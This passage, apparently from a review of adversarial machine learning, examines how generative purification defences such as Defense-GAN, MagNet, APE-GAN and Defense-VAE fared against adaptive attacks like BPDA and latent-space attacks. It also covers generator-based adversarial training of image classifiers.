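- An attack with an unlimited perturbation budget still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

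None of these should happen if the attack is working properly. They caution that the list may not cover every case, but it worked well on thermometer encoding. Combined with adversarial training, that defence had a reported accuracy of 80% under white-box attack, but a black-box attack reduced it to 67%. A better white-box attack then reduced it to 30%. The black-box result had therefore correctly indicated that the 80% figure was too high, but understated by how much.

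### The signs in Defense-GAN's results

Classifier A's lower accuracy under black-box attack is an example of the second sign, and the other three classifiers that Samangouei and colleagues tested show it too. These are Defense-GAN's accuracies on MNIST at ε = 0.3:

| Classifier | White-box FGSM | Black-box FGSM, substitute B | Black-box FGSM, substitute E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98.8% | 93.1% | 91.4% |
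| B | 95.6% | 90.6% | 88.4% |
| C | 98.9% | 93.6% | 92.2% |
| D | 98.0% | 92.7% | 91.6% |

The attacker who knew less reduced accuracy more in all eight comparisons, by between 5 and 7.4 percentage points. Each figure is based on nearly 10,000 test images, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The white-box column therefore can't show the worst that a fully informed attacker could do.

The Carlini-Wagner results show another of the signs. The attack had no limit on the size of the perturbation, yet Defense-GAN kept at least 91.6% accuracy on MNIST. The attack failed partly because its run was short, but real robustness can't explain any of the failure. No classifier is robust to unlimited changes, since an attacker could replace a seven with a picture of a three. Athalye and colleagues took the failure as evidence that unrolling the search ruins the gradient.

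### Adversarial examples inside the generator's range

Their first attack on Defense-GAN avoids the search by changing variables. A perfect projection leaves an image unchanged if that image is already in the generator's range. The attacker can therefore look only at images of the form G(z), and solve

$$\min_z \; \|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z)).$$

The first term keeps the result close to the original image x. The second is low when the classifier gets G(z) wrong, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The gradient passes through the generator only once, so it doesn't vanish or explode.

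Athalye and colleagues trained a Wasserstein GAN using the published code, and trained an MNIST classifier to 99.3% accuracy. For each image, they started from the latent vector whose output was closest to the image and ran 50,000 optimisation steps, which took less than a minute.

The attack on the ideal projection found an adversarial example for every image. The mean size of the change was 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for attacks on the undefended classifier. Both figures are ℓ2 lengths divided by the 784 pixels, since the paper also gives the second as 1.45 before division. The first is about 2.1 before division, so even a perfect Defense-GAN would only force the attacker to make a change about 46% longer. Samangouei and colleagues had expected adversarial images to lie outside the generator's range, but on MNIST the range contains them, as with the shift along the line in the two-pixel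 example.

However, these images failed against the real Defense-GAN. Its search starts from random codes and stops after a fixed number of steps, so it usually ends at a different code from the one the attacker chose. The attack also looks for the smallest change that works, so its images probably lie just past the classifier's boundary, where a small shift is enough to restore the right answer.

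Jalal and Dimakis saw the same thing with photographs of faces. They found pairs of very similar generated faces that a gender classifier labelled differently, but none of these changed the output of the whole system when it used the real projection. They also attributed this to the imperfect projection. Some of the remaining protection therefore came from the inaccuracy of the search, and a defender who made the search more exact would lose it.

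### Approximating the backward pass

For their second attack, Athalye and colleagues kept the real projection and replaced only its gradient. They call the method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Let g be the projection and f the classifier's output. In its simplest form, BPDA treats g as though it returned its input unchanged, but only when computing the gradient:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

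The attacker runs the defence on the current image, computes the classifier's gradient at the reconstruction, uses that gradient to change the current image, and repeats. This treats the defence as if it returned its input unchanged, which is a reasonable approximation because a purifier should return something close to its input. Each step may still point in a somewhat wrong direction, so BPDA tends to need more steps than an attack with exact gradients.

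In the two-pixel example, the classifier's own gradient is (−0.5, 1.5), while the true gradient through the projection is (0.5, 0.5), about 63 degrees away. An attacker who follows the classifier's own gradient still makes progress, but much of the perturbation goes into a difference between the two pixels, which the projection removes.

BPDA reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 55%, and the largest successful change had a normalised size of 0.0051. In slides for a conference talk on this work, Carlini (2018) listed Defense-GAN as only partially broken and offered it to the audience as a challenge.

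The same method was far more effective against PixelDefend, which Song and colleagues had presented at the same conference. PixelDefend uses a different generative model, which assigns a probability to each pixel given the pixels before it. It replaces the input with an approximation to the most probable image within a fixed ℓ∞ distance of it. Song and colleagues claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 and, like Samangouei and colleagues, thought that an attack through the whole system would be too difficult and require too much computation. BPDA reduced the accuracy to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) still lists 9% as PixelDefend's robust accuracy in a comparison of purifiers.

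A likely reason for the difference is how well the approximation fits. PixelDefend's output has to stay within a small distance of its input, so treating it as unchanged is nearly right. Defense-GAN's output can be anywhere in the generator's range, however far from the input, and two runs on the same image can give different outputs. The 55% may therefore be due more to BPDA's weakness here than to Defense-GAN's strength.

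### From 55% to 3%

Jalal and Dimakis returned to the search inside the generator's range and dealt with the problem that had defeated it. Since the real projection lands near the attacker's image instead of exactly on it, they looked for an image whose neighbours the classifier also gets wrong. For an image x with true class y, they solve

$$\hat{z} = \arg\max_z \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(C\Big(G(z) + \sigma\frac{\tau}{\|\tau\|_2}\Big),\, y\right)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\|G(z)-x\|_2}{784} \le 0.0051.$$

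C is the classifier, and the loss 𝓛 is its highest score for any wrong class minus its score for the right one. The vector τ is random noise, and dividing it by its length and multiplying by σ gives a step of length σ in a random direction. Averaging over τ is expectation over transformation again, with the noise replacing the projection's unpredictable error. If the loss is high on average, the classifier is wrong at most points around G(z), so the attack depends much less on where the defence's search ends.

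The attack starts from the code z whose output is closest to x. At each step it draws 100 noise vectors, adds them to the current image, and changes z to raise the total loss. A second variable adjusts how heavily the attack penalises an image that exceeds the budget. The attack restarts several times and keeps the best result. It never runs Defense-GAN's projection while searching for the perturbation, so the length of that projection has no effect on the gradient.

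Jalal and Dimakis tested two settings of the defence on the 10,000 MNIST test images. The first followed Athalye and colleagues, with 20,000 search steps and 20 restarts, and accuracy fell to 3% with σ = 0.5. The second used the original 200 steps and 10 restarts. That search varies more from run to run, so they had to try σ values from 1 to 3.5 for each image, but accuracy still fell to 5%.

The 5% figure slightly favours the attacker. According to *MAD-VAE* (Morlock and Wang, 2020), Jalal and Dimakis counted an image as correctly classified only if the defence got it right at every noise setting. Morlock and Wang tested Defense-VAE, a related defence that replaces the search with a trained network, and found its accuracy was 33.5% by this strict count and 44.4% over all the attacked images together. Requiring success at every setting is fair when an attacker can test the attacks in advance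 and choose the best, but some of a randomised defence's failures will be due to chance. This doesn't affect the 3% result, which used a single noise setting.

The two attack papers also describe the budget differently. Athalye and colleagues call 0.0051 the maximum distortion of their successful attacks, while Jalal and Dimakis call it the average and say they used it as their maximum. Both attacks had the same limit if 0.0051 was the maximum, but if it was the average, some of the earlier successes used larger changes than the later attack allowed. The fall from 55% to 3% therefore did not come from a larger budget.

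### Does the attack change the digit?

The budget of 0.0051 corresponds to an ℓ2 length of about 4.0 (0.0051 × 784), nearly three times the average change needed to fool the undefended classifier. Jalal and Dimakis used lengths of 1.5 and 2.5 to test their own adversarially trained MNIST classifiers.

Morlock and Wang object that a latent-space attack of this size can turn one digit into another, because it moves among the images the generator can produce, which include all ten digits. If a four now looks like a nine to a human, the label "nine" is correct, and the evaluation wrongly counts it as an error. They show an attacked MNIST digit that changed class at an ℓ2 distance of 3.82, just within the budget, and say there are many more.

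The arithmetic supports them. Spread evenly over the picture, a change of length 4.0 alters each pixel by only 0.14, which would leave any digit readable. But the same length lets an attacker switch 16 pixels completely between black and white, since √16 = 4. Those pixels could form a bar two pixels thick and eight long, which could be enough to close the top of an open four. A search through a generator's range tends to redraw strokes, so the concentrated change is more relevant. Jalal and Dimakis noticed something similar with faces, where their attack often introduced small but meaningful differences such as facial hair.

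It is harder to say how much of the 3% result this explains, because Morlock and Wang don't report how many digits changed class. Asking people to label the attacked images would answer the question directly, but none of these papers reports doing so. For the objection to bring accuracy back even to the earlier 55%, the attack would have to have turned about half of all the test digits into different digits with a change of 4.0 or less. That seems like a lot, but nobody has ruled it out.

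Morlock and Wang also had a reason to look for a flaw in the attack, because all three of their variants of Defense-VAE, which added new training terms, did worse under it than the plain version. The variants' accuracies were 38.6% to 43.5%, against 44.4% for the plain version. They suggest that more of their variants' images may have changed class, but every version faced the same kind of attack, and they give no count to show that class changes were more common for their variants.

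The objection matters less for the earlier results. Against an ideal projection, the attack inside the generator's range succeeded every time with an average length of 2.1, about half the disputed budget, although some individual changes must have been longer. BPDA follows the classifier's gradient in pixel space and has no particular tendency to produce a new digit. So the true accuracy at a length of 4.0 may be somewhat above 3%, but the 55% accuracy under BPDA is already far below the 98.9% that classifier A kept under the original Carlini-Wagner test.

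These attacks limit the perturbation's ℓ2 length and allow any single pixel to change completely, whereas Defense-GAN's FGSM tests used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The 3% and 5% figures therefore don't apply to that budget. The best evidence for it is still the black-box accuracy of 88.4% to 93.6%, which comes from a one-step attack and is an upper bound on white-box accuracy.

### Does an expensive attack leave some protection?

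Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is not more robust to white-box attacks just because they take more computation, even if needing 50,000 steps per image would deter many attackers. If two defences are equally robust and one takes ten seconds to attack instead of one, they write, its robustness "has not increased". They also consider it meaningless to limit an attacker to fewer than several thousand steps.

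Defense-GAN shows why long computing time is an unreliable barrier to attack. BPDA has to run the projection at every step. If the timings from Samangouei and colleagues scale up proportionally, one projection with 20,000 steps and 20 restarts would take about 80 seconds on their graphics card, so 1,000 steps of BPDA would take nearly a day for one image. The attack by Jalal and Dimakis avoids this computation by leaving out the projection, and it works better. A defender who relies on an attack being slow cannot rule out that someone will find a faster one.

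The defender also has to run a search on every image, clean or not, while an attacker spends computation only on the images worth attacking. Defense-GAN could still cause real difficulty for attackers who must respond within milliseconds or can't see the generator's weights. That is a narrower claim than white-box robustness, and a defender would need to test it in the setting concerned.

Exact gradients have become easier to compute since 2018. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes methods for computing them through purifiers that run many steps, where memory is often the obstacle. One method, checkpointing, stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the rest when needed. The paper lists GAN-based purifiers among the defences that are particularly susceptible to attackers with accurate gradients, but it cites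 earlier work for this and reports no new test of Defense-GAN. No one appears to have directly re-evaluated Defense-GAN in 2025 or 2026.

The methods that broke Defense-GAN are still in regular use. *DRIFT* (2025) combined BPDA with EOT to attack four classifiers defended by JPEG compression, which can blur out small perturbations. Accuracy fell from 45–81% on clean images to zero on all four. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) attacked JPEG compression on images of web-shop pages meant for AI agents. Accuracy was 40% when the attacker didn't know about the defence and 8.3% when they did.

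Computational limits still affect these evaluations too. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) uses BPDA because exact gradients through its purifier take too much time and memory. *DRIFT* could not compute full gradients for one purifier on the available hardware and left that entry blank, which is more informative than reporting the result of a weaker attack as robustness.

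*FlowPure* (2025) calls BPDA a weaker attack than one using exact gradients of a simplified version of the purifier, and concludes that none of the purifiers it tested is effective against an attacker with full gradient access. Newer results measured under BPDA may therefore overstate robustness. *PurSAMERE* (2026), for example, reports 69.1% accuracy under 20 steps of BPDA by an attacker who knows the random seed. Defense-GAN also looked partly robust under BPDA, until somebody designed an attack based on the errors in its projection.

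## Can a network trained to remove perturbations handle new attacks?

Defense-GAN runs a long search for every image. Several other defences instead use a trained network to clean an attacked image in a single pass. These networks are fast, and they often work against attack algorithms that were not used in their training, provided the attacker targeted only the classifier. They give almost no protection against an attacker who takes the cleaning network into account, because a single pass through a network is easy to differentiate.

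### MagNet: learning from clean images only

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. MagNet trains autoencoders on clean images to minimise the squared difference between an image x and its reconstruction AE(x). One autoencoder, the "reformer", replaces the original image with its reconstruction before classification. Others act as detectors, which reject an image if the reconstruction error ‖x − AE(x)‖ exceeds a threshold. On MNIST, MagNet sets the threshold so that each detector rejects at most 0.1% of clean validation images. The detectors are intended to catch large perturbations, and the reformer to remove small ones.

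*MagNet* reports accuracy above 99% on MNIST for nine of ten attacks, including 99.5% under the Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 attack. Accuracy was 92.0% under the tenth, the version of Carlini-Wagner that limits how many pixels change. Training used no attacks, so all ten were unseen. However, the attacker knew the classifier but not the defence, and the accuracy figures count a rejected attack as a success for the defence. The FGSM tests also used small perturbation budgets of 0.005 and 0.01, at which the undefended classifier was still 96.8% and 91.1% accurate. The Defense-GAN tests used a budget at least 30 times larger.

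MagNet also reports running the Carlini-Wagner attack on the reformer and classifier together, and every attack succeeded. To counter this, MagNet trains eight autoencoders, with a penalty for resembling each other, and picks one at random for each test. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was about zero when the attacker had used the same autoencoder as the defender, and above 90% when the two differed. Picking at random gave about 81%, as expected if the attacker guesses right one time in eight (7/8 × 92.5% ≈ 81%). The random choice would not protect against a single perturbation that fools all eight.

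### APE-GAN: learning from pairs

Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017), in *APE-GAN*, trained a generator on pairs of images, each a clean image x and an attacked version x′. The generator takes x′ as its input, where an ordinary GAN would take a latent code, and outputs a cleaned image G(x′). A discriminator D tries to tell cleaned images from clean ones. For a picture of W by H pixels, the generator's loss is

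$$\ell_G = 0.7 \cdot \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{i,j}\big(x_{ij} - G(x')_{ij}\big)^2 \;+\; 0.3\,\big[1 - \log D(G(x'))\big].$$

The first term is low when the output matches the clean image pixel by pixel. The second is low when D takes the output for a clean image. Only the first term depends on which digit was there originally, since a realistic picture of the wrong digit would satisfy D. The discriminator's loss is the usual one:

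$$\ell_D = -\log D(x) - \log\big(1 - D(G(x'))\big).$$

(The paper prints log D(G(x′)) as the last term, which would reward D for accepting cleaned images, but its text describes the usual contest.)

Every attacked image in training came from FGSM, with ε = 0.3 on MNIST. Shen and colleagues then tested the cleaner on several other attacks. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the classifier by a linear one and steps towards the nearest class boundary. L-BFGS is the optimisation attack from the paper that introduced adversarial examples. JSMA changes the most influential pixel at each step until the class changes. Converted from error rates, the accuracies were:

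| Attack on MNIST | Classifier alone | With APE-GAN |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 (used in training) | 3.7% | 97.2% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.4 | 2.0% | 79.0% |
| L-BFGS | 6.6% | 97.8% |
| DeepFool | 2.9% | 97.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner, ℓ2 | 0.0% | 98.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner, ℓ∞ | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner, few pixels | 0.0% | 73.0% |
| JSMA, few pixels | 2.2% | 61.4% |

The cleaner handled new attack algorithms well when they made small changes spread over the image. It did much worse against attacks with a larger perturbation budget than in training, and against attacks that change a few pixels a lot. The high figure for the Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 attack is less impressive than it looks because Shen and colleagues ran the attack at its lowest confidence setting. At that setting, it stops as soon as the image crosses the class boundary, so even a slight change by the cleaner can restore the right answer.

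They call these attacks white-box, but the attacker had full knowledge only of the classifier. None of the attacks took the cleaner into account.

### Defense-VAE: replacing the search with an encoder

Li and Ji (2018), in *Defense-VAE*, kept Defense-GAN's idea of a latent code but trained a network to find it. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which turns an image into a probability distribution over latent codes, and a decoder, which turns a code drawn from that distribution into an image. It normally learns to reproduce its input. Li and Ji gave it the attacked image and asked for the clean one, using the loss

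$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|x+\delta)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x+\delta)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term is low when codes for the attacked image x + δ decode to the clean image x. The second term keeps the encoder's distribution q close to a standard Gaussian p(z), so the codes stay where the decoder works well.

Defense-VAE cleaned 1,000 images in 9 seconds, while Defense-GAN took 442 seconds at its usual settings. On MNIST, Defense-VAE's average accuracy over the three white-box attacks from the Defense-GAN paper was 94.9%, or 97.6% when Li and Ji also fine-tuned the cleaner and classifier together. Defense-GAN averaged 97.4%. The comparison gives Defense-VAE an advantage because it was trained on 12 attacked versions of each image, made with the same three attacks, while Defense-GAN was trained without attacked images.

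Li and Ji also tested generalisation directly by leaving one attack out of training at a time, presumably on Fashion-MNIST's pictures of clothing, since the accuracies match their table for that dataset. Leaving out FGSM lowered accuracy by at most 1.7 percentage points, but the cleaner had still trained on the version of FGSM with a random first step, which is nearly the same attack. Leaving out Carlini-Wagner lowered accuracy from 74–87% to 31–44%. Adding DeepFool to the training attacks raised it to 72–85%, which Li and Ji attribute to DeepFool's similarity to Carlini-Wagner. The cleaner had therefore learned to remove particular patterns of perturbation, and it handled unseen attacks well mainly when they resembled those used in training.

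That seems to contradict the result for APE-GAN, which was trained on FGSM alone but still handled Carlini-Wagner attacks on MNIST. Clothing is harder to classify than digits, which may explain some of the gap. The attacks also differed in strength. Li and Ji used learning rates of 6 to 12, hundreds of times higher than the usual 0.01 for this attack, which probably produced larger perturbations.

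Li and Ji reported no attack that took the cleaner into account. Tests in *MAD-VAE* showed that the latent-space attack that broke Defense-GAN also does heavy damage to Defense-VAE.

### Training without pairs

Two other designs use a discriminator but don't need matched pairs of clean and attacked images.

Lindqvist, Sugrim and Izmailov (2018), in *AutoGAN*, used an autoencoder as the generator and the discriminator as the classifier. They tested it only on telling threes from sevens. The discriminator has four outputs: real three, real seven, generated three and generated seven. To classify an image, AutoGAN passes it through the generator, then adds the discriminator's "real" and "generated" probabilities for each digit.

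AutoGAN was trained without any attacked images, so FGSM was an unseen attack. In the best case, it classified 89% of FGSM images correctly, compared with 1% for an ordinary classifier. The 89% is somewhat optimistic because Lindqvist and colleagues reported the best test result from 50 rounds of training. The attacker also computed FGSM on the discriminator alone, without accounting for the generator that the attacked image then went through. The only other test used random Gaussian noise, which isn't designed to fool the classifier.

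One of Lindqvist and colleagues' own experiments casts doubt on whether the generator removes perturbations at all. They trained an ordinary classifier on the generator's output and used it in place of the discriminator. Its accuracy on attacked images was 50% at ε = 0.1 and 0.2, 1% at 0.3 and 3% at 0.4. Guessing would give 50%, so at 0.3 and 0.4 the classifier still misclassified nearly every image the generator had processed. They conclude that the defence needs both networks, and that it is safer because attackers can reach only the discriminator, though this safety depends on the generator staying hidden.

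Żelaszczyk and Mańdziuk (2021), in *Adversarial defenses via a mixture of generators*, trained several generators to compete. They split the MNIST training images in half, kept one half clean and attacked the other, choosing the attack at random. Every generator processed each attacked image, a discriminator scored the results, and they updated only the generator with the highest score. The system received no information about which attack produced an image, which digit it showed or what the clean version looked like. To keep one generator from scoring highest on every image early in training, they first trained all the generators to copy their input.

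With three attacks (FGSM, PGD and DeepFool) and three generators, a separate classifier reached 84.4% accuracy on the cleaned images. With five of each it reached 64.2%, and with nine, 63.3%. The 84.4% was a lucky result, since two repeat runs gave 74.1% and 82.7%, and ten runs with a quicker starting procedure averaged 74.2%. Accuracy dropped after three attacks because the fourth attack added was heavy uniform noise, and the set of nine also includes heavy Gaussian noise. People can't read those images either, and even generators trained on just one of these two attacks gave accuracies of 18.9% and 11.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

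The generators in the nine-attack system specialised somewhat. Most handled a wide range of attacks, while a few won only on the two kinds of heavy noise. This specialisation didn't raise accuracy, since a single generator with slightly more weights than all nine together scored 66.7%. Żelaszczyk and Mańdziuk prefer the mixture because its parts are easier to inspect and reuse.

The paper describes the test examples as previously unseen, but they are new digits under the same attacks as in training, so the experiments don't test an unseen attack. The attacks also targeted the classifier alone.

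### Attacking the cleaner and classifier together

If the cleaner G is an ordinary network, then G followed by the classifier f is simply a deeper network. An attacker can differentiate through both with the chain rule:

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(G(x)), y\big) = J_G(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_u L(f(u), y)\Big|_{u = G(x)},$$

where J_G holds the derivatives of the cleaner's output with respect to its input. Defense-GAN's search would multiply hundreds of such matrices together, but here there is just one pass and the gradient is exact. The attacker doesn't need BPDA. In the two-pixel example of projection onto a line, the factor J_G would cancel the part of the gradient that the cleaner removes and leave only the part that gets through.

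Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, attacked APE-GAN using its published code. They ran their standard ℓ2 attack on the generator and classifier together, f(G(x)), instead of the classifier alone, f(x), aiming for a randomly chosen wrong class each time.

For MagNet, they kept to its designers' graybox threat model. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and looked for one perturbation that fooled all of them:

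$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\sum_j \ell\big(f(R_j(x+\delta))\big) + d\sum_j \max\big(D_j(x+\delta) - \tau_j,\, 0\big).$$

R_j is the j-th reformer, and ℓ is zero or less once the classifier outputs the attacker's target class. D_j is the j-th detector's reconstruction error and τ_j its threshold, so the last sum is zero when no detector rejects the image. Carlini and Wagner made their own detectors stricter than the defender's, rejecting 1% of clean images instead of 0.1%, to give the perturbation a margin of safety. They then tested the perturbed images on a MagNet whose autoencoders they had not used in the attack.

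| Defence | Dataset | Success rate | Mean ℓ2 length, no defence | Mean ℓ2 length, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| APE-GAN | MNIST | 100% | 2.04 | 2.17 |
| APE-GAN | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.43 | 0.72 |

On MNIST, MagNet forced attackers to use a perturbation 37% larger, and APE-GAN only 6% larger. An ideal projection onto Defense-GAN's range required one about 46% larger. Choosing randomly among autoencoders helped MagNet little, because a perturbation that fools 32 of them usually fools the next one too.

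Carlini and Wagner also found that APE-GAN increased the perturbation in the attacked images by darkening faint lines that the attack had introduced. The average distance from the original was 4.3 before cleaning and 5.8 after. (These distances appear to be on a different scale from the 2.17 in the table.)

A cleaner can even weaken a classifier that was already robust. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) tested three cleaners on CIFAR-10 in front of adversarially trained classifiers. Adding a cleaner could significantly reduce robust accuracy under adaptive white-box attacks. According to the paper, designers usually train cleaners on attacks made against the classifier alone, but changing the training examples didn't completely solve the problem.

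The obvious remedy is to train the cleaner against attacks on the cleaner and classifier together. *Towards Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defenses using Adversarially Trained Autoencoders* (2019) does this and claims robustness to adaptive white-box PGD. But this is adversarial training that updates the cleaner's weights instead of the classifier's, so the designer still has to choose a norm and a perturbation budget in advance.

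### Attackers who don't know about the cleaner

A cleaner still gives some protection when the attacker targets the classifier without knowing that its inputs are cleaned first. Against FGSM images transferred from a substitute network on MNIST, Defense-VAE averaged 97.6% accuracy, compared with 91.7% for Defense-GAN and 48.7% for the undefended classifiers.

Even this protection depends on the kind of attack. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, attacked an undefended classifier and tested the resulting images on the same classifier protected by MagNet. Their attack extends the Carlini-Wagner objective with a penalty on the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. At each step it cancels every pixel change below a set size and shrinks the others, which concentrates the perturbation on the pixels that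 matter most. About 90% of these images got past MagNet on MNIST and about 80% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% and 52% for the plain ℓ2 attack.

The successful ℓ1 perturbations on MNIST were nearly twice as long in ℓ2 as the successful plain ones, but length alone doesn't explain the difference. Raising the plain attack's confidence setting makes its perturbations longer, and MagNet still stopped at least about 90% of them at every setting. Larger autoencoders didn't solve the problem. However, Lu and colleagues could not reproduce MagNet's published results and had to train their own copy, which may have been weaker than the original.

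APE-GAN and the original MagNet also had their worst MNIST results against attacks that change few pixels, probably because these cleaners remove faint changes spread over the whole picture well, whereas a few strongly altered pixels look like ink. A defender who relies on an attacker's ignorance therefore also relies on the attack being of a kind the cleaner can remove. Carlini and Wagner beat MagNet without access to its weights, so keeping the cleaner's weights secret isn't enough.

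## Can a generator learn to produce the attacks a classifier must resist?

An attack generator, which outputs perturbations instead of images, can replace FGSM or PGD in adversarial training. Training alternates between teaching the generator to fool the current classifier and teaching the classifier to resist the generator's attacks. Researchers hope the generator will find attacks that nobody would have thought to include.

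The results so far are modest. Generators that receive only the image have given protection against PGD ranging from fair to none. Generators that also receive the classifier's gradient do at least as well as PGD training in their designers' tests, and train faster. One such method appeared to beat PGD training by five percentage points on MNIST, but the lead disappeared when Croce and Hein (2020) tested both networks with the same stronger attack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*.

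### The Generative Adversarial Trainer

Lee, Han and Lee (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Trainer*, proposed an early version. Let F(x)_y be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class y. The generator's input is the gradient of that probability with respect to the image:

$$\Delta = \nabla_x F(x)_y.$$

The classifier's loss is J = −log F(x)_y, so the loss gradient is −Δ / F(x)_y, which is Δ reversed and rescaled. The generator therefore starts from much the same information as FGSM, which keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient. A generator can learn a more complicated rule for turning the gradient into a perturbation G(Δ).

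Its loss has two terms:

$$L_G = F\big(x + G(\Delta)\big)_y + c_g\,\|G(\Delta)\|_2^2.$$

The first term falls as the classifier loses confidence in the right answer, and the second keeps the perturbation small. The generator produces huge perturbations if the constant c_g is too low and none if it is too high, so the designer has to search for a value in between.

The classifier trains on clean and perturbed images together:

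$$L_F = \alpha\, J(x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, J\big(x + G(\Delta), y\big),$$

with α set to one half. Each round of training goes as follows. The program draws a batch of images, computes their gradients and updates the generator once to lower L_G. It then draws another batch, computes gradients and perturbations for it, and updates the classifier once to lower L_F.

Lee and colleagues considered training the generator fully before each classifier update, but rejected this because it would take too much computation and was likely to cause overfitting. They argue that the generator will stay close to its optimum if the classifier changes slowly enough. But they set the classifier's learning rate to a thousand times the generator's, so the classifier probably changed much faster than the generator, which makes it doubtful that the generator stayed close to its optimum.

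The penalty on the perturbation's length also replaces the fixed budget ε of the usual min-max problem. The generator can make small perturbations for images that are easy to misclassify and larger ones for those that aren't, which Lee and colleagues see as an advantage over FGSM. But the classifier is no longer trained to be robust within any stated budget.

### Better accuracy on clean images

Lee and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has as many images but a hundred classes. They first trained a generator against a fixed, undefended classifier. When perturbations were small, the generator lowered the classifier's accuracy more than one-step gradient attacks with perturbations of the same size.

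They then trained classifiers against the generator and attacked them with a one-step gradient attack in the ℓ2 norm. In their plots, the new method gives higher accuracy than FGSM training, though some of that lead was already present on clean images. They ran no iterative attack, and a one-step attack can't distinguish a robust network from one with masked gradients, as FGSM training had already shown.

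Much of the paper's claim concerns ordinary generalisation, meaning accuracy on new, unperturbed images. These are mean accuracies over 50 runs:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-100, clean |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.5% | 44.3% |
| Random perturbations | 77.6% | 44.4% |
| One-step attack, ℓ∞ | 78.1% | 45.2% |
| One-step attack, ℓ2 | 78.0% | 45.7% |
| Dropout | 78.5% | 46.3% |
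| Generative Adversarial Trainer | 80.3% | 50.4% |
| Generative Adversarial Trainer + dropout | 81.6% | 50.7% |

Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is a standard way to reduce overfitting. The generator helped more than dropout, especially on CIFAR-100, where the gain was about six percentage points. The standard deviations were all below 0.8 points, so the difference isn't noise.

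The gain in accuracy on clean images may not carry over to better networks. Lee and colleagues chose a small classifier because it had more room to improve, and left out several common techniques that would have raised its accuracy. When Wang and Yu later trained a stronger network against a generator, in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019), its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.6% to 91.1%, and that of a wider network fell from 94.7% to 91.3%. A classifier can also become more accurate on clean images without becoming harder to attack.

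The method took three to four times as long as training with a one-step attack, so it wasn't a cheap replacement for FGSM.

### A generator against a fixed classifier

It is much easier to train a generator to attack a classifier that doesn't change. Baluja and Fischer did this in *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (2017). For one large image classifier, training the attacker took hours, whereas training the classifier had taken weeks. They suggested a defence in which the classifier would train against a changing collection of such networks, aimed at different wrong classes. They thought this more varied set of attacks might make the classifier generalise better.

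AdvGAN, which Xiao and colleagues introduced in 2018, also began as an attack. Its generator turns an image into a perturbation. As Wang and Yu describe it, a discriminator checks that the attacked image still looks like the originals, while the target classifier stays fixed. The discriminator does not classify the image. After training, the generator can attack a new image in one pass, without computing the classifier's gradient for it.

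A generator that succeeds against a fixed network may not be a useful opponent in joint training. Dhillon and Pavse tried both settings on MNIST in *Generative Adversarial Networks for Adversarial Training*. Their classifier was a small fully connected network with 98.3% clean accuracy. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, FGSM lowered its accuracy only to 85.4%, while a trained generator found a weakness that FGSM missed and lowered it to 20.4%.

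Dhillon and Pavse then trained the classifier and generator together, in four versions. The generators could no longer lower accuracy below about 97%. Dhillon and Pavse think this was because the generators had stopped learning, rather than because the classifiers had become robust, and their FGSM results support them. A classifier trained on FGSM images did better under FGSM than the generator-trained ones at almost every budget. The exception, at a budget of 0.1, was a version whose generator had first been trained alone.

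The baseline trained on FGSM, so it had an advantage in this comparison. A fairer test would have used PGD, which neither classifier had trained on, but the study doesn't include that test. Dhillon and Pavse tried different learning rates and extra updates for the generator, but neither improved the results.

The same study examined calibration, which is how well a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. If a calibrated classifier gives a hundred answers with 80% confidence, about eighty should be right. Under FGSM attacks of up to 0.1, the FGSM-trained classifier was the best calibrated. The generator-trained classifiers looked somewhat better calibrated than undefended ones, but the plots were too erratic for Dhillon and Pavse to draw a firm distinction.

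### Playing one game within a fixed budget

Wang and Yu object that the Generative Adversarial Trainer doesn't solve a single min-max problem. Its generator minimises a probability plus a penalty, and its classifier minimises a different quantity. They gave both networks the same objective:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \sum_i L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \lambda \sum_i L\big(\theta,\, x_i + \varepsilon\, G_\phi(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

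Here θ and φ are the parameters of the classifier and the generator, and λ was 1 in the experiments. The generator's last layer applies tanh, which keeps every output between −1 and 1. Multiplying by ε then keeps the perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget, so there is no penalty term to tune. The generator takes the image as input but receives no gradient, so it has to learn the current classifier's weaknesses through its own training.

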